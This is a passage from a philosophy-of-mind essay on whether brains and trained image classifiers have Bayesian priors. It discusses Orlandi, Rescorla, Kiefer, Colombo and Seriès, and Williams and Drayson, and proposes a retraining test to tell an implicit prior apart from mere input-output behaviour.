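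Orlandi answers that the prior is a bias, a feature that makes a system more likely to respond in one way than another without representing anything. In a brain, it could be a connection that makes one group of neurons more likely to fire when another group does. Rescorla's review describes Orlandi's comparison with an optical smoke detector, which works because smoke particles deflect light. Adding that the detector represents this fact would explain nothing more about how it works.

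Orlandi counts the final percept as a representation because it can be wrong, guides action, and can stand for something absent, such as the bump that a flat picture doesn't contain. Priors seem different for three reasons. They only make a hypothesis more or less probable, rather than serving as premises. They don't show up elsewhere in a person's thinking, and people are unaware, for instance, that their prior for the direction of light peaks slightly to the left. Argument also doesn't change them, just as illusions persist when we know that they are illusions. Orlandi accepts that real inference needs represented premises, and therefore denies that using a prior is inference.

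Orlandi thinks the same is true of artificial networks. A network trained to detect faces develops connections that push it towards the right response, and we can understand how it works without treating those connections as assumptions. Success with a Bayesian model wouldn't change this, because Bayesian models also fit the activity of retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, and Orlandi thinks those cells represent nothing.

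The claim that each prior is confined to one part of the system is the easiest of the three reasons to test. Rescorla's 2024 book *Bayesian Models of the Mind* cites an experiment by Adams, Graf and Ernst in which experience of light from an unusual direction changed how people perceived both shape and lightness. We would not expect this if each task had its own bias. But the effect was confined to perception, and Orlandi allows that exposure to a changed environment can alter a bias even though argument cannot.

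### Rescorla's case for real priors

Rescorla accepts that priors are real mental states. He argues that if a Bayesian model explains perception well, that is a reason to think it approximately true, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles. This argument doesn't depend on the ambiguity of images. Philosophers call his position realism. Instrumentalists, who oppose it, treat a model as a useful tool for prediction and take no view on whether the things it refers to exist.

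The review also answers Orlandi's suggestion that we could skip the prior and cite the environment directly. A physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the net force on it without explaining where the force comes from. Explaining the force by the masses of other bodies does not make it irrelevant to the acceleration. Similarly, overhead sunlight may explain why we have a prior, and the prior may explain why the disc looks like a bump.

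Rescorla's most distinctive argument is about how priors change. In an experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer, people judged distances from their own movement through a virtual environment. Their estimates were biased towards the session's average distance, although they got almost no feedback. Suppose someone's estimate weights the measured distance by 0.8 and the session's average by 0.2. A distance of 10 metres would seem like 9.6 metres in a session that averages 8, and like 10.8 in one that averages 14. A realist can explain the difference by saying that the person's prior changed to match recent experience. An instrumentalist can say that the responses changed but, according to Rescorla, has no principled explanation of why they changed in this direction.

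A rule without probabilities could produce the same shift by blending each measurement with a running average of earlier ones. To exclude this explanation, we would need to see the pull towards the average get stronger as the measurements got noisier, in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. But even the simpler rule stores an average of past distances that affects every later estimate, so it has something that works like a separate prior.

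Rescorla does not think that everything sensitive to probabilities has beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block had described pea plants whose roots were divided between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, but the level was steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low. A person following decision theory would choose the same way if they avoided risk when rich and took risks when poor, but pea plants presumably represent no probabilities. Block concluded that perception might also follow Bayesian norms without representing probabilities. Rescorla replies that the plants' sensitivity to frequencies in the world is no evidence that they have degrees of belief, and that nobody has a detailed Bayesian model of root growth that predicts as much as the best models of perception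 do.

By this standard, an ordinary classifier provides little evidence of a represented prior. Its outputs depend on how often light came from above in its training pictures, but a plant's growth could also depend on how often light came from above without the plant representing that frequency. Rescorla allows that a look-up table, or a system that learned from rewards, could imitate Bayesian inference without performing it. Changes in a classifier's behaviour after further training on labelled pictures don't add evidence either, because the labels supply feedback that Petzschner and Glasauer's participants did not have.

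Rescorla also maintains that no non-Bayesian model explains as much as the best Bayesian ones, and cites the model that explains motion illusions with a slow-speed prior. MotionNet is now at least a partial rival, since it reproduced some of those illusions even though slow motion was no more common than fast in its training. But its weights were fixed after training, so it does not explain why exposure to fast motion changes how people perceive speed, a result Rescorla also cites.

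Realism about priors does not require the brain to list each probability. A list covering every possible speed would need infinitely many entries. Rescorla expects the brain to encode priors implicitly, for instance through a few neurons whose activity determines the mean and variance, or through a tendency to produce some samples more often than others. He calls these encodings implicit only because they do not list the probabilities one by one. Neurons that encoded a prior's mean and variance would still count as an explicit prior in the sense used so far, because a researcher could read it out or replace it.

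### Can association be inference?

Kiefer defends a more literal reading of Helmholtz's claim that perception is inference than Rescorla does. Orlandi thinks that perception is not inference if priors are only learned connections, but Kiefer replies that inference can consist of such connections.

Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100, wetting the streets each time, and cleaning lorries wet the streets on another 20 days. Rain then supports "the streets are wet" with a strength of 1, because the streets are wet whenever it rains. Wet streets support "it rained" with a strength of only 0.5, because it rained on half of the wet days. A learner who associates the two through experience ends up with links whose strengths depend on the same proportions. Kiefer therefore sees no way to tell a simple inductive inference from an association by looking at the structure of the representations.

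The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suggested that associations are symmetrical, so that if rain brings wet streets to mind, wet streets must bring rain to mind just as strongly. Kiefer answers that connections between neurons aren't symmetrical. According to a standard theory of learning, the connection from neuron A to neuron B gets stronger when B fires just after A, but this doesn't strengthen any connection from B to A.

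For Kiefer, a transition is an inference if it tends to lead from truths to truths and makes the whole set of representations more coherent. The representations must be capable of being true or false, but they don't need to be built like sentences. Kiefer also thinks it doesn't matter whether "light comes from above" counts as a belief, as long as the steps between the states it connects are inferential. Kiefer accepts the last premise of the argument from ambiguity only in this weak form, since the reasoner doesn't have to represent the prior as another premise.

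Kiefer's main example is an artificial network that Hinton and Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a hypothesis or a piece of evidence and is either on or off. A hypothesis unit switches on at random, with a probability given by the same formula as the activation of McClelland's sigmoid unit. Its weights can therefore encode likelihoods, and its threshold (the negative of its bias) can encode the prior. How often the unit is on then represents the hypothesis's probability. The units keep updating until the network settles, which tends to make the hypotheses consistent with the evidence and with one another.

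The threshold seems the obvious place to find this network's prior. But we can't simply read a prior off a bias, because the bias may also have to account for absent evidence, as the unit that classified discs showed. Kiefer mentions this complication in a footnote and considers it surmountable.

One worry is that this makes inference too easy to find. Kiefer describes people who ignore how rare a disease is as reasoning correctly with a prior of one half. Given a positive result from the earlier virus test, which is right 80 per cent of the time, they would put the probability of infection at 80 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. If any mistake can become sound reasoning from a different prior, the problem of model indeterminacy returns. Kiefer replies that inference is only as widespread as representations that can be true or false, and that a good theory of representation will limit those.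 On the theory Kiefer favours, a network represents the world if its structure as a whole mirrors the structure of the world, as a map does. This also answers Orlandi, who asked whether individual parts were map-like.

That limit may well exclude the ordinary image classifier. Kiefer suggests that the map-like theory could rule out simple feedforward networks, in which activity passes once from input to output. The Helmholtz machine learns with the help of a generative model but recognises images in a single feedforward pass, which Kiefer says arguably isn't inference in the full sense. A standard classifier also makes only one pass, without revising its hypotheses in light of one another as Hinton and Sejnowski's network does.

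### Describing behaviour without describing the brain

Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain*, question the evidence that brains use priors at all. Their main example is an experiment from 2002 by Ernst and Banks, in which people judged the heights of ridges by sight, by touch, or by both. If the prior is flat and the errors in the two senses are independent and bell-shaped, the best combined estimate has a variance of

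σ² = σ²(sight) × σ²(touch) / [ σ²(sight) + σ²(touch) ]

If sight has a variance of 1 and touch has a variance of 4, the combined variance should be 0.8. If noise raises the variance for sight to 16, the combined variance should rise to 3.2. Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately and found that when people used both, their variance was very close to the predicted value.

Following Maloney and Mamassian, Colombo and Seriès object that a process very different from Bayesian inference could produce the same behaviour. They add that researchers often choose the prior and the loss function to keep the mathematics simple, so we have little reason to expect either to correspond to something in the brain. Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior in their model of cue combination, so even a good fit can't show that anyone represents a prior, although Knill and Pouget had called cue-combination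 experiments perhaps the most persuasive evidence that the brain codes probabilities.

Colombo and Seriès therefore recommend instrumentalism for now. They would change their minds if researchers could estimate someone's prior and loss function in one task and then, without adjusting them, predict that person's behaviour in another, much as in tests of Bayesian transfer. They would also want accurate predictions about neurons. For example, one theory predicts that the response of certain neurons to sight and touch together is the sum of their responses to each alone.

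Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, reply that this treats two questions as one. The first is whether a model describes only inputs and outputs or also the mechanism between them. The second is whether we should believe the model or merely use it. A model can leave out the mechanism and still be true and explanatory. For example, biologists explain why some cicadas emerge after a prime number of years by showing that such cycles rarely coincide with those of other creatures, without describing any mechanism inside the insect. Physicists also use ideal gases in explanations without being instrumentalists about physics.

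We can explain the output of a network trained on our discs in this way. The network outputs 0.8 because light came from above in 80 per cent of the training pictures and that output minimises the expected loss. This explanation is informative, and it would be equally true of two networks with completely different hidden layers. We can be realists about this explanation without supposing that either network represents the light.

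Williams and Drayson also deny that realism about Bayesian mechanisms requires explicitly encoded priors, and they count Orlandi's appeal to biases as one possible form of realism. They add that Orlandi proposed in 2018 that updating according to Bayes' rule does suggest representation. That proposal brings Orlandi's view closer to Rescorla's and makes it relevant whether a system updates.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

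The word "prior" can refer to a frequency in the world or to a degree of belief. Rescorla illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. Someone who mistakenly thinks the coin is fair has a degree of belief of 0.5 in heads, and Bayes' rule applies to that degree of belief.

Jacob Feldman's *Tuning Your Priors to the World* (2013) argues that a prior is not necessarily ideal because it matches environmental frequencies, as vision scientists often assume. Matching the frequencies one has observed can be a mistake. If light comes from above 80 per cent of the time, there is about one chance in three that five discs will all be lit from above. An observer who set the prior to the observed frequency would then be certain that light never comes from below, and no later picture could change that. An observer who first treated every possible frequency as equally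 likely would put the probability of light from above at 6/7, or about 0.86. Feldman recommends moving away from observed frequencies and towards simpler, more even priors whenever the environment is uncertain.

A training set supplies the frequencies of its own images, which can differ from those in the world. ImageNet, for example, overrepresents dogs. Whether training also produces degrees of belief depends on what the network does with the resulting numbers. An output of 0.8 works like a degree of belief if a robot weighs it against the harm a mistake would do, but matching a frequency isn't enough to make it one.

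The same caution applies to people. Seriès and Seitz describe a study in which people who were unsure of a line's tilt judged it to be closer to horizontal or vertical than it was. The priors that explained these errors matched the distribution of edges in photographs. Rescorla would expect this match if people have learned a prior, and Orlandi would expect it if the environment has shaped their wiring, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right.

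### What to conclude about a classifier

Philosophers could conclude that a classifier with no explicit prior isn't Bayesian, that it is Bayesian only in how its outputs depend on its inputs, or that it performs inference with an implicit prior.

If having an implicit prior means only that different training frequencies would have produced different weights, every trained classifier has one, and the claim adds nothing to a description of the network's inputs and outputs. To add something, the claim must mean that something in the network, however spread out, functions as a prior. Changing it should then change the network's answers to all the pictures it is relevant to, as Bayes' rule requires.

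The retraining test described earlier can help separate the three conclusions. In that test, a network learns from other kinds of picture that light now comes from above 20 per cent of the time instead of 80. The training task, such as predicting where a hidden shadow falls, has to depend on how common each direction of light is. The table shows the probability of a bump predicted under each conclusion for the plain disc and for the noisy disc with a shadow that reveals the light's direction.

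| Conclusion | Both discs before the change | Plain disc afterwards | Shadowed disc afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Bayesian | No reason to expect 0.8 | No reason to expect 0.2 | No reason to expect 0.8 |
| Bayesian only in inputs and outputs | 0.8 | No reason to expect 0.2 without training on plain discs | No reason to expect a particular value |
| Inference with an implicit prior | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

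The claim that the network is not Bayesian also implies that no single prior will fit its outputs across many pictures. Plain discs can't test this, because they come in only two kinds and some pair of priors over shape and light will fit any two outputs. We would need discs with varying amounts of shadow and noise. We would also have to fix the likelihood in advance, based on the known process that generated the pictures, because otherwise someone could always save the Bayesian description by inventing another generative model.

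For ordinary classifiers, the Bayesian description of their inputs and outputs currently has the most support, at least for the kinds of input common in training. The stronger claim about an implicit prior remains open until someone runs this kind of test on a photograph classifier.

### Do the conclusions carry over to brains?

Trained networks weaken the argument from ambiguity as it applies to brains. A network that works like a two-entry table gives the right answer for an ambiguous disc without having any premise about light from which to infer it, so the right behaviour does not require a represented prior. Evolution and learning, like network training, act on what a system does, so they could have produced brains of this kind. But as Rescorla points out in reply to Block, that possibility is no reason to think that evolution is more likely to produce imitation than real inference.

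Brains may have priors even though classifiers manage without them. Brains have extensive feedback connections, and Kiefer cites evidence that activity in frontal areas influences visual areas while people are recognising objects. Brains therefore meet a condition for inference that a feedforward classifier does not. People also adjust to new conditions within a single experiment, sometimes with little or no feedback on their performance, while a classifier's weights are fixed after training.

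If brains use priors, those priors may be hard to locate. Colombo and Seriès quote Rust and Stocker, who think it unlikely that any one stage of visual processing represents a single component of a Bayesian model. The best evidence may therefore come from how behaviour changes, as when new experience of lighting alters both perceived shape and perceived lightness. Researchers could run the same experiment on networks. If a network with no separable prior adjusted just as quickly, without feedback and across tasks, it would provide the specific rival explanation that Rescorla asks instrumentalists for. None of the vision networks described so far has done this.
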